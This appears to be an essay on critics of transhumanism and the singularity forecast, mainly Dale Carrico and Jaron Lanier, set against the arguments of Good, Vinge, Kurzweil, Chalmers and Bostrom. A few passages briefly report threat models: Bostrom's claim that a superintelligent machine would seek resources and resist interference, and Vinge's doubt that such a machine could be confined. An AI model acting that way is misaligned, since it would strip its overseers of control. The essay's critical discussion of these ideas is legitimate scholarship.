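# Critics of transhumanism on the singularity and machine superintelligence, 2007 to 2019

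## The singularity forecast and the people who opposed it

Transhumanism is a movement whose adherents believe people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Many transhumanists also expected the singularity, a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than humans would make change too fast or too strange to foresee. Singularitarians are people who expect the singularity and think people should prepare for it or bring it about.

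Between about 2007 and 2019, the singularity forecast was attacked by writers including a physicist, a rhetorician, a political theorist, a novelist and a magazine editor. They argued that its proponents reasoned badly and that belief in it harmed public life. Several added that it led people to surrender their judgement to machines. The critics did not share a political position, and they did not all object to the same claim.

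### From Good to Kurzweil

The expectation that machines will overtake people is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote the version that was later widely quoted. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than any that people could design, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded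 that the first ultraintelligent machine was the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, named the singularity in 1983 and made the full case for it ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To be less vague than earlier forecasters, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so close that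 the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on steady improvement in computer hardware. He described what would follow only by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals, and remarked that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He thought no government could prevent the singularity, because a country that outlawed the research would give another country the advantage.

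Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, or if philosophical arguments against machine minds are sound, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever develop a mind.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave dates for the prediction. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because both use the products of one stage to build the next. He told Fortune that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, is only one instance of this law. He estimated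 that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, hence his claim that the twenty-first century would bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs step by step. He put the combined power of all living human brains at 10²⁶ computations per second. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That would buy a billion thousand-dollar units, so one year's production would match the power of all human brains. By the mid-2040s a thousand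 dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production would have a billion times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil considered the first milestone too small to call the singularity, so he placed the singularity at the second.

AI Impacts could not see why the singularity should begin when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence a billionfold rather than when the two are equal. The group also noticed that Kurzweil's calculation compares the machines added in one year with all existing brains, and that he never measured progress in software against progress in hardware, although he agreed that both were necessary. The mismatch between yearly additions and existing totals makes little practical difference, but the arbitrary threshold matters more because Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on it.

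Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them, and wrote that future machines would be human even where they were not biological. His confidence rested partly on his forecasting record, which is disputed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. The publisher's summary of his sequel still dates the singularity to 2045, but the predicted gain in human intelligence has fallen from a billionfold to a millionfold.

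### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several predictions, some of which could be right even if others were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute in California, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Kurzweil represents accelerating change, the claim that technical change speeds up further technical change. In the strong form, it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. Vinge represents what Yudkowsky called the event horizon, the claim that minds above the human level would make the future different in kind. In the strong form, nobody could foresee that future at all, just as nobody can predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. Good and Yudkowsky himself represent the third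 claim, the intelligence explosion, in which technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop because the improved mind can work on the next improvement. In the strong form, this resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. A hard takeoff is a version in which intelligence goes from about human level to far above it in days or months.

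These claims support one another in their moderate forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that such a world is unforeseeable. It also contradicts Good, because machines working at the speed of transistors would not keep to a human timetable. A critic's objection to one claim may therefore not apply to another. Evidence that chips are improving more slowly, for example, undermines Kurzweil's dates but does not affect most of Good's argument. The Singularity Institute said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would come, and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law would not solve.

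Critics who conflated the three ideas had some excuse, because the forecasters had done so first. Vinge based his date on hardware trends, took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good, and added the opaque wall. Kurzweil's list of principles includes machines that improve their own design ever faster. Yudkowsky had once mixed the ideas too. In a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete, he supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that artificial intelligences take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the workers now run twice as fast, and the ones after that take six months and then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this a "speed explosion" and pointed out that it is logically independent of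 an intelligence explosion, because a faster mind need not be a better one. He added that physical law rules out the infinite version of either.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought academics had neglected the idea and wanted its opponents to say exactly where it fails. He therefore restated Good's argument as three premises:

1. The equivalence premise: before long there will be AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
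2. The extension premise: if there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++, or superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence follows. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so accepting the argument commits someone to far less than accepting Kurzweil's timetable does. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at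 somewhat over one half.

He gave two reasons for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, and engineers will in time be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, and a machine with no inner life could still change the world. A critic who denies that a computer could be conscious or truly understand anything has therefore not denied the premise.

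Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first make an AI. Human reproduction creates human-level minds, but simply doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning or artificial evolution to leave room for improvement, and he expected emulation to at least help researchers find a method that could be improved.

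The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise, and within it on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, each generation can improve on the last by at least the same ratio, and enough generations can reach any level of intelligence. Without it, progress may level off. In Chalmers's example, a gain of 10 percent is followed by gains of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, and so on, and even an endless series of such gains adds up to only about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thought the thesis plausible.

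He also tried to make the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single quantity. The argument then requires one capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and other capacities people care about that increase with it. He conceded that it is an open question how closely the ability to program is tied to the ability to do science or wage war. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people or machines might decline to take the next step.

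The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk on the argument. The published paper does define them, although "as far above us as we are above a mouse" is not a precise measure. Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on the paper, and the argument finally received the academic attention he had asked for.

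### The movement, and the turn from promise to danger

People can accept these premises without being transhumanists, but the forecast was discussed for decades on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and much of that audience was transhumanist. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, groups the movement's hopes into longer life, greater intelligence and greater wellbeing, and treats the singularitarians as one wing of it. Others in the movement did not expect an intelligence explosion soon and looked to genetic engineering and drugs instead. The two camps also differed about immortality. Some hoped to repair the body, while others hoped for mind uploading, which means copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Thomas also describes a libertarian wing, often linked with Silicon Valley, and a left-leaning one around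 the sociologist James Hughes.

Three organisations come up repeatedly in the dispute. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, a membership society later renamed Humanity+, in 1998 to make the movement respectable to the public. The Singularity Institute, a small research charity that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, first aimed to build superhuman AI and later concentrated on making it safe. Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started in 2008, resembled a business school and sold short courses on fast-moving technologies to executives and founders. A critic who wrote of "the singularity movement" might have meant any of these, although they were different kinds of organisation.

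Fear had always been part of the forecast. Good made the machine's docility a condition of his, though Kurzweil and Chalmers both stop quoting him just before he states it. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine. Yet the best-known version of the idea in 2005 was Kurzweil's, which promised that people could live as long as they want. In *The Singularity* (2012), published on Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher separated three questions: whether an intelligence explosion will happen, whether the resulting machines would have goals hostile to ours, and whether anyone could avoid building them. Depending on the answers, a reader can expect a catastrophe or a paradise.

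*Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, shifted the debate towards catastrophe. He avoided the word "singularity", which he considered muddled and too utopian, and relied little on curves or dates. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and resist interference. The fate of humanity would then depend on such a machine much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and from then on sceptics had to answer warnings as often as promises. They could no longer rely on the objection that had worked against Kurzweil, that he was selling immortality, because it did not apply to Bostrom.

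### The critics

The opponents fall into three rough groups. The first group rejected transhumanism itself. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught in the San Francisco area, attacked it for years on his blog as "superlative futurology", politics disguised as prediction. Richard Jones, a British physicist who worked on nanotechnology and published *Against Transhumanism* in 2016, doubted the movement's engineering claims and disliked its ideology. Charles Rubin, a political theorist at Duquesne University, argued in *Eclipse of Man* (2014) that the transhumanist idea of progress ends in discarding human beings.

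Others objected mainly to the singularity and had few objections to technology or to changing the human body. The British novelist Charles Stross, who had written one of the best-known singularity novels, *Accelerando*, explained in 2011 why he did not believe in the singularity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* and one of the most enthusiastic technology writers of his generation, wrote a long attack on the idea of superhuman AI in 2017. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was closer to them than to Rubin, although he worried most about how the belief affected those who held it.

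In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied believers in the singularity and compared their hopes with Jewish and Christian expectations of the end of the world. People less interested in the study of religion than he was later used the comparison against the believers.

Only some of these critics deny any of Chalmers's premises. Kelly does, because he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could increase without limit. Stross's doubt that anyone would want a humanlike AI is a defeater in Chalmers's sense. Rubin could accept every premise and still object, because he thinks the outcome would be bad. Carrico mainly objects to the forecast's present effect on democratic politics, and his objection would still apply if the forecast came true.

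These critics are often grouped together as "anti-transhumanist", a label their opponents used more often than they did. It suits Jones, who more or less put it on his title page, and it suits Rubin and Carrico in opposite ways. Transhumanists also used the word "bioconservative" for people who oppose radical enhancement in order to protect human nature or dignity. That is fair to Rubin but badly wrong for Carrico, who wrote from the democratic left and defended people's right to alter their own bodies. Even "anti-transhumanist" is a poor fit for Stross and Kelly, and Geraci was a scholar of the movement before he was any kind of opponent. Labels for the other side are hardly more reliable. Thomas notes that Kurzweil declines to call himself a transhumanist.

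## Carrico: the singularity as anti-democratic politics

Dale Carrico worked alongside some of the transhumanists he criticised. He taught rhetoric at Berkeley, and from 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the IEET, whose executive director was James Hughes. Both men wanted a guaranteed basic income, and they sat on the same conference panel about it in 2005. By 2007 Carrico was arguing on his blog, Amor Mundi, that people who await the singularity damage democratic politics now, whatever machines may later be able to do. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), an academic article, gives the most orderly version of the case, as a series of distinctions beginning with the word "technology".

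### Many technologies, and progress for someone

Carrico denies that there is any such thing as technology in general. There are only particular tools and techniques, and at any moment some are improving fast, some have stalled and others have been discarded. People also use the word selectively. Clothes, ploughed fields and languages are human inventions, but they are so familiar that hardly anyone calls them technology. He concludes that it makes no sense to say that technology is accelerating, or to be for or against it. People who sort one another into friends and enemies of technology stop asking who makes a given device, who uses it and who is worse off because of it. Carrico calls this myth, the French critic Roland Barthes's term for describing arrangements that could have been otherwise as if they were facts of nature.

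The existence of many technologies does not show that technology cannot accelerate. An economy has many prices, yet statisticians combine them into a price index, and someone could try to build a similar index of technical change. A weaker version of Carrico's point still holds, because whoever builds the index has to decide what to count and how much weight to give it, and a forecaster who counts mostly computers will find that technology is speeding up. The objection does not apply to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because that argument concerns only one ability, designing intelligent machines.

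The second distinction concerns progress, which Carrico holds is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends. He quotes C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that what people call man's power over nature is a power that some men hold and may or may not share. Carrico says the same of "enhancement", which always raises the questions of who benefits, for what purpose, and with what drawbacks and risks. Schooling that raises a pupil's examination marks may leave less room for critical thought. Cosmetic surgery may bring a face closer to a celebrity's but make it less distinctive. He allows that people who have agreed on an end can measure progress towards it, but he objects to those who treat progress as an end in itself, because they no longer have to say whom it is for.

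The physicist Richard Jones, a sympathetic reader of Carrico, agreed with him about technology but was less sure about his view of progress. In *Does transhumanism matter?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones wrote that his life was much better than his grandparents' and that billions of people could say something similar. His grandmother grew up in rural North Wales with no electricity and almost no healthcare. Carrico need not deny any of this, since warmth and health are specific ends that nearly everyone shares. Jones also thought that future progress was not inevitable and that people would have to work for it, which is most of what Carrico wanted him to accept.

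### Moore's law as destiny

People can avoid an argument about ends by presenting their own ends as neutral or the outcome as inevitable. Carrico thought futurists relied heavily on inevitability, and his main example was Moore's law. Gordon Moore had only counted transistors, but others paraphrased his observation as a general law that chip performance doubles every two years or so. Many futurists then inferred that artificial intelligence must arrive, then a machine equal to a human, and soon afterwards one far superior, whether or not anyone wanted it and whether or not its designers understood intelligence.

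Carrico replied that faster chips help only if the ideas behind the machine are sound. If those ideas are wrong, he wrote, nobody should expect Moore's law to produce a superintelligence any more than a growing pile of sand or abacuses would. He believed they were wrong. He argued that AI's champions left out the social and bodily sides of intelligence, that they had always been mistaken when they expected AI soon, and that the brain was more like a gland than a computer.

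This is a fairly weak objection to AI. The comparison with abacuses refutes only the view that hardware is enough, which few of the forecasters held. Kurzweil agreed that software was also necessary, and the Singularity Institute suspected that it was most of the problem. The comparison assumes its conclusion when used against forecasters who expect good software as well as fast chips, because an abacus runs no program and the dispute is about what a program could do. The failed predictions that Carrico had in mind in 2013 are stronger evidence against the forecasters' dates than against the possibility of AI. He also did not explain what a gland does that a computer could not imitate.

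Carrico is stronger on politics. Every technical advance depends on people who pay for research, test it, publish it, teach it, regulate it and decide who gets the results. Those people could have chosen differently, and calling the outcome inevitable takes their choices out of the discussion. His best example concerns United States senators who quoted futurologists on rising lifespans and wanted to raise the ages at which people could retire and join Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Carrico objected that the life expectancy of working people at retirement age had not risen nearly as much as the senators claimed. If he was right, labourers would lose years of their pensions because of a bad forecast. Automation was likewise supposed to bring everyone leisure, but he argues that without strong unions or progressive taxes, the gains went to the people at the top.

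In these examples, it is clear who makes the prediction and who loses by it. Carrico never gives an equally clear example involving superintelligence.

### Superlative futurology

Carrico saw the singularity as part of a larger business of selling the future. What he called "mainstream" futurology fills World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. Its practitioners identify trends and write scenarios. He regarded a trend as a story that someone constructs afterwards, usually to pass off a recommendation as a description. He considered a scenario poor science fiction, with a setting in which readers imagine themselves but no plot or characters. Commercial futurologists use trends and scenarios to sell products and to give investors short-term predictions.

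Carrico uses the term "superlative futurology" for forecasts that turn a real field of work into a promise of escape from human limits. Questions about secure networks and usable software become a promise of superintelligence. Medical research and access to care become superlongevity, or a body with almost unlimited powers. Providing for everyone's welfare becomes superabundance, a world so rich that nobody need argue over shares. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched these promises to God's knowledge, power and goodness, a comparison with religion that other critics developed further. Superlative futurists also tend to join organisations, pay dues and follow leaders. Carrico noticed that what he considered a close reading of their texts could feel to them like hate speech.

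Carrico thought the two kinds of futurology differed in degree, because advertisers of anti-ageing cream and people who expect to upload their minds both exploit a dislike of ageing bodies and material limits. The second group merely say openly what the advertisers imply. This was one reason he spent so long on a movement he considered marginal. He gave another in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, where he warned that most of the reactionary movements of modern times had begun as small groups of young men sure that they held the keys to history.

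In 2009 Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger and supporter of the Singularity Institute, accepted Carrico's description. According to Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*, he called the three terms "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He said achieving them would be extremely hard and might not happen in his lifetime, but was "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress".

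Carrico answered on Amor Mundi that these were not goals, because a goal affects what a person does next, and believing that a machine will one day solve every problem does not help anyone fix a security flaw in a network. He thought people professed the belief mainly to show other believers that they belonged. He then offered Anissimov a dilemma. If "superintelligence" means better software, almost everyone already approves of it and nobody needs a movement to promote it. If it means something at odds with the work programmers do, its supporters cannot take credit for that work. In another Amor Mundi post (2009), he dismissed the defence that such things are at least logically possible, because people have no reason to expect most logically possible things.

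The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a distant aim can change which work people choose to do now. In the comments, Anissimov gave the example of ageing. He claimed that most specialists treat it as unstoppable, whereas someone who hopes to defeat it would attack its biochemical causes, and that this research could be useful even if nobody ever lived indefinitely. Carrico called this nonsense and said that medical researchers solve the problems they can. They do, but somebody also decides which problems to fund, and a distant aim can affect that decision.

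Carrico's charge that the superlative aims are incoherent has a similar gap. He pointed out that theologians have never reconciled perfect knowledge with unlimited power, and he treated superintelligence as a simple picture of omniscience, like a child's image of God as an old man with a beard. But Chalmers's AI++ only has to be far more intelligent than any human, a standard that is vague but not contradictory. The forecast also doesn't depend on anyone's aspirations. If Good's reasoning is right, engineers could set off an intelligence explosion even if every transhumanist were confused about why they wanted one.

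Carrico's objection does hold against the hope that a superintelligence would solve all our problems. Many problems exist because people want incompatible things, and knowing every fact would not settle whose wishes should give way. One of his readers, who signed himself Mitchell and thought the transhumanists broadly right about what technology could do, suggested "nobody can escape finitude, error or politics" as a slogan for the whole critique. He also called Carrico the most helpful opponent transhumanism had ever had, which did not seem to please Carrico.

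Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, conceded more than Anissimov did. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlative thinking was nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism needed it. He wrote that some theologies describe gods who are still progressing, and that objections to a perfect and unlimited God do not apply to them. A transhumanist could likewise hope for great improvement without expecting perfection or believing that it was bound to come. Cannon also rejected Carrico's claim that transhumanism without the superlatives was simply Carrico's own politics of universal healthcare and reproductive choice.

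Cannon's first point is sound, since the definition of transhumanism doesn't require inevitability. He is less convincing about what remains without the superlatives. He calls the difference one of "esthetic", and adds that some ideologies are powerful because of the very features that Carrico considers cult-like. He expected such an ideology to outlast one that "expresses itself most fully in eloquent moderation". He may have been right, but Carrico had always said that feeling and belonging sustained the movement.

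### Bioconservatives and "The Future"

Carrico thought bioconservatives made the same mistake as transhumanists, though his opponents often assumed that a critic of transhumanism must want to keep human beings as they are. In his account, transhumanists identify with an ideal superior human who does not exist yet, and bioconservatives with an ideal natural human who never existed. Both then judge living people against their ideal and claim the authority to say what a proper human body or life is, whatever those people may want. He called both positions eugenic. His own test was consent, so he held that well-informed adults under no pressure should be free to accept or refuse a safe treatment, whether it makes them more typical or less.

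He also accused bioconservatives of believing the transhumanists' publicity. Lewis feared a class of "Conditioners" who would one day remake human nature at will, and so assumed a mastery that scientists did not have. Carrico preferred the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who argued that scientists cannot use science to settle whether an achievement such as space travel raises the stature of man. She thought they had to discuss it in ordinary language with everyone else, as fellow citizens.

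The charge of eugenics fits a transhumanist who claims to know which human being is best, but not one who only defends choice. Hughes told IEET that transhumanism makes the modest claim that it would be good if people were allowed to use technology to overcome the traditional limits of body and brain. That is close to Carrico's own rule. Carrico still suspected Hughes of having a fixed idea of the optimal body, and complained that Hughes had described disabled people who value their unusual ways of living as extremist. The essay in question mentions only "radical disability rights groups" that opposed genetic engineering and human enhancement, so Carrico's evidence on this point is thin.

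Carrico's last distinction is between "futurity" and "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many people with different aims share the world and nobody can know what they will do together. It resembles what Arendt called natality, the capacity to begin something new that every birth brings into the world. "The Future" is what one group now hopes or fears, projected forward as everyone's destination. This distinction underlies the aphorism that gives *every futurism is retro futurism* its title, which Carrico (2016) said he often repeated. He meant that people who claim to describe a coming age mostly enlarge the prejudices of their own.

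Taken strictly, this would rule out predictions Carrico relied on. He warned of dangerous climate change, and climate scientists also work from the present to describe a future nobody has voted for. He dealt with this by separating models from trends. Every proper discipline, he wrote, has models of how things behave and can use them to look ahead, while a trend is only a narrative. The distinction is reasonable, but it means critics cannot dismiss the singularity merely because it is a claim about the future. They have to examine whether the reasoning behind it is closer to a climate model or to a sales pitch, which requires the kind of technical argument Carrico usually considered beside the point.

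### Whose interests, and whether the forecast is true

A prediction can suit powerful people and still be correct, just as a forecaster paid by an oil company might rightly predict a cold winter that raises its profits. Discussing Bostrom, Carrico conceded that it is best to judge arguments on their merits, but asked whether it was not also relevant that Bostrom had helped to found two of the movement's organisations and directed a third institute with similar concerns. Those ties are a reason to check Bostrom's premises more closely, but they cannot show that any premise is false.

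Asking who wants a future can also mislead people about who would benefit from it. Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) replied to a different critic, who had listed better quality of life through medical breakthroughs among the singularity technologies that only white men could want. The post imagined asking someone kept indoors for years by chronic pain whether they wanted such breakthroughs. Carrico would not have made that critic's mistake, since he supported medical research. But he did describe self-identified transhumanists as mostly white, male and well off, and their social position has no bearing on whether a treatment or a machine would work.

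Carrico's claim about interests also needs its own evidence. In the comments on Amor Mundi, Anissimov asked how talk of superintelligence was supposed to help established powers. He argued that if Carrico meant oil companies and military contractors, their lobbyists surely did more for them than anyone discussing Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's name for superhuman AI that is safe for people. He added that the superlative organisations had little money or influence, and that if their philosophy was as hollow as Carrico said, it was unlikely to spread. Carrico said he had answered all this many times and would not do so again.

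Carrico had answered elsewhere that people who claim special knowledge of accelerating change use it to justify bypassing public debate. He added that talk of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) steers governments towards the kind of large centralised projects that corporations and armed forces like to run. This mechanism is plausible, but he illustrated it with geoengineering and gave no case in which a belief in superintelligence had produced such a decision. Anissimov's argument from weakness, however, was better in 2009 than after 2014, when Gates and Musk were recommending Bostrom's book. Carrico also claimed that talk of superintelligence diverted attention from present harms, which is a separate question of evidence.

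Carrico's politics does depend on a forecast in one place. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he was "absolutely certain" that if something like superintelligence ever arrived, it would come through piecemeal struggles over day-to-day technical questions among the people affected. Futurists who argued about it years in advance, he thought, would not have clarified any of those struggles. This is a prediction about speed, and he offered no evidence for it. A hard takeoff, over in days or months, would leave no time for piecemeal struggle, so people would have to argue about it in advance or not at all. In that case his advice to ignore the subject would no longer hold, though his objection to the language of inevitability would, because people would still have chosen to build the machine.

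### Hughes and the "Robot Cultists"

Hughes is the best evidence against the claim that transhumanism must be anti-democratic. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he proposed a "democratic transhumanism", later renamed "technoprogressivism", which Carrico also called his own views. Hughes wanted public funding for research, independent agencies to test new treatments, and universal access to those that proved safe. He expected robots and AI to make more and more people unemployable, and wanted a basic income for them. He agreed with Carrico that technology would not make society more equal by itself.

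Hughes defended the movement's record in *A progressive interpretation of transhumanist politics*, an essay written for Michel Bauwens of the P2P Foundation, which promotes cooperation between equals. He traced transhumanism to the Enlightenment, which had an egalitarian wing as well as a free-market one. He reported polls in which roughly 40 to 50 percent of transhumanists placed themselves on the left and only a quarter on the economic right. He wrote that the singularitarians were a "subculture" and that many transhumanists outside it had turned to the serious work of regulating dangerous technologies.

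Carrico's reply on Amor Mundi, *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), accused Hughes of presenting incidental views as central to transhumanism and the singularity as a fringe belief. He said that hardly any transhumanists campaigned for a basic income, while an overwhelming majority seemed to believe in some version of the singularity. Carrico gave no figures for either claim. Hughes's polls count against Carrico's picture of a movement full of market libertarians, but they do not settle how common belief in the singularity was, since people on the left can hold it too.

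Carrico also objected to the "big tent" in which Hughes welcomed socialists, greens and anarcho-capitalists as contributors to one vision. He argued that these groups' politics determine which technologies they would build and for whom, so a movement that sets those differences aside to be "for technology" ends up helping whoever already has power. This is a fair criticism of the big tent, but it does not show that Hughes's own programme was undemocratic. Carrico readily called many of Hughes's positions "genuinely progressive".

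Hughes's later writing partly supports Carrico's account of the movement. Hughes (2010), in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, described transhumanists as torn between faith in inevitable progress and a rational awareness that it might not happen. In another essay of the same series, he defended liberal democracy against transhumanists who "anxiously await being governed by superintelligent machines", as The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism, put it. A democratic transhumanism was therefore possible, but its chief advocate had to argue for it against others in the movement. A second writer in The New Atlantis welcomed his middle way but complained that he never explained why fatalism about technology was so common among transhumanists. Carrico's explanation was that believers wanted to be spared politics.

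A contributor to The New Atlantis who sided with Carrico in the larger dispute, and called one of his attacks "pretty much spot-on", still wanted him to stop calling his opponents "Robot Cultists". The contributor argued that more transhumanists cared about biological enhancement than about robots or AI, that the comparison with a cult was mostly wrong, and that repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as the people he was attacking. Readers debated the first point in the comments. One insisted that nearly all online transhumanists were counting on superhuman AI to deliver everything else they hoped for. Another, who put his own hopes in cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, replied that AI was a delusion and that he had no need of it.

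The third objection is the hardest to answer. Carrico wanted ordinary citizens to discuss technology in ordinary language, as Arendt had recommended, but he wrote for readers who already knew his private vocabulary and shared his contempt. A sympathetic reader of his reply to Hughes complained that he had to read one sentence about ten times, and advised Carrico to use fewer syllables.

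## Lanier: treating machines as persons weakens human judgement

Carrico judged the singularity by its effect on politics, while Jaron Lanier traced the harm to people putting up with bad computer programs because the makers call them intelligent. Lanier had been chief scientist of a company whose face-recognition work Google bought, and by 2010 he was at Microsoft Research. He admired most of the techniques that researchers call artificial intelligence, but disliked the story many of his colleagues told about them, that programs are turning into persons and will soon surpass humans.

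Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called this outlook "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs. The first two are that patterns of information give the best understanding of reality and that people are no more than such patterns. The last is that computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. He called the essay half a manifesto because the other half would have praised the humane computer culture developing outside the technical elite. His 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget* extended the objection to the web. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, he argued that early users had made their own free-form home pages, and that companies then commodified this voluntary work in a way that suited a particular view of people and computers.

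### Lowering the standard

Lanier's argument begins with the Turing test. Turing took a machine's success as a sign that it had reached the human level, but Lanier replied that the judge might have sunk to the machine's level instead. The test only compares the two, so it cannot show which of them changed. Lanier thought machines passed small Turing tests every day, whenever people tolerated stupid software.

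Lanier argues in his essays that companies present programs as intelligent, often with a name and a personality, as Apple did with Siri. People grow up learning to get along with others, so they treat the program with some of the tact they would show a person. They change their behaviour to fit what it can register, and they accept what it tells them, usually because they have nothing to compare it with. When the result is bad, they blame the machine and forget the people who built it. In 2000 he wrote that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility".

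Lanier's first example was borrowing. Americans took out loans they did not need, he said, because the programs that calculated their credit ratings rewarded a record of borrowing. He argued that they made themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart, and that they kept trusting the ratings during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies at a time of great prosperity. He later made a similar argument about schools in a 2016 debate in New York held by Intelligence Squared U.S. (now Open to Debate). He complained that teachers were teaching to the test, in whatever way looked good to an algorithm that did not quite capture good teaching.

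These examples show people adapting to a crude measure, but they do not show that anyone mistook the measure for a mind. A borrower who takes out a needless loan may understand how simple the program is. She does it because the bank will act on the score, and she would do the same if a clerk added up the points on paper. Teachers taught to the test long before computers marked tests. The second step of Lanier's process can therefore happen without the first.

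Lanier made a better case for the first step in *The First Church of Robotics*, an essay for the New York Times in August 2010. He argued that the idea of AI lets people avoid accountability by pretending that machines can take on human responsibilities. The public was expected to trust algorithms to assess its taste, a student's progress and a homeowner's credit risk, but Silicon Valley did not trust them in the same way with its own important decisions. He observed that no engineer seemed ready to let an algorithm compete with Steve Jobs in choosing the features of a new smartphone. He advised everyone else to double-check every conclusion an algorithm offers, as a careful pedestrian looks both ways even when the light is green.

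Lanier's fullest example concerned taste. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk for the discussion website Edge, Lanier (2014) said that Netflix had few films to stream and that its recommendations distracted customers from this. Customers thought the system was intelligent because many of the films it did have were fine. He did not blame Netflix, whose business was theatrical illusion. But he thought people were accepting advice on books, music and lovers in the same way, with no idea what they would have chosen otherwise. He sometimes erased his history on a site, or kept several identities there, to see how the advice changed.

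Lanier also argued that a recommendation system learns from choices its own recommendations have already influenced. Unless it observes people who have never seen its suggestions, it can learn only which of its manipulations work, not what people like. He called the result "not so much a rise of evil as a rise of nonsense".

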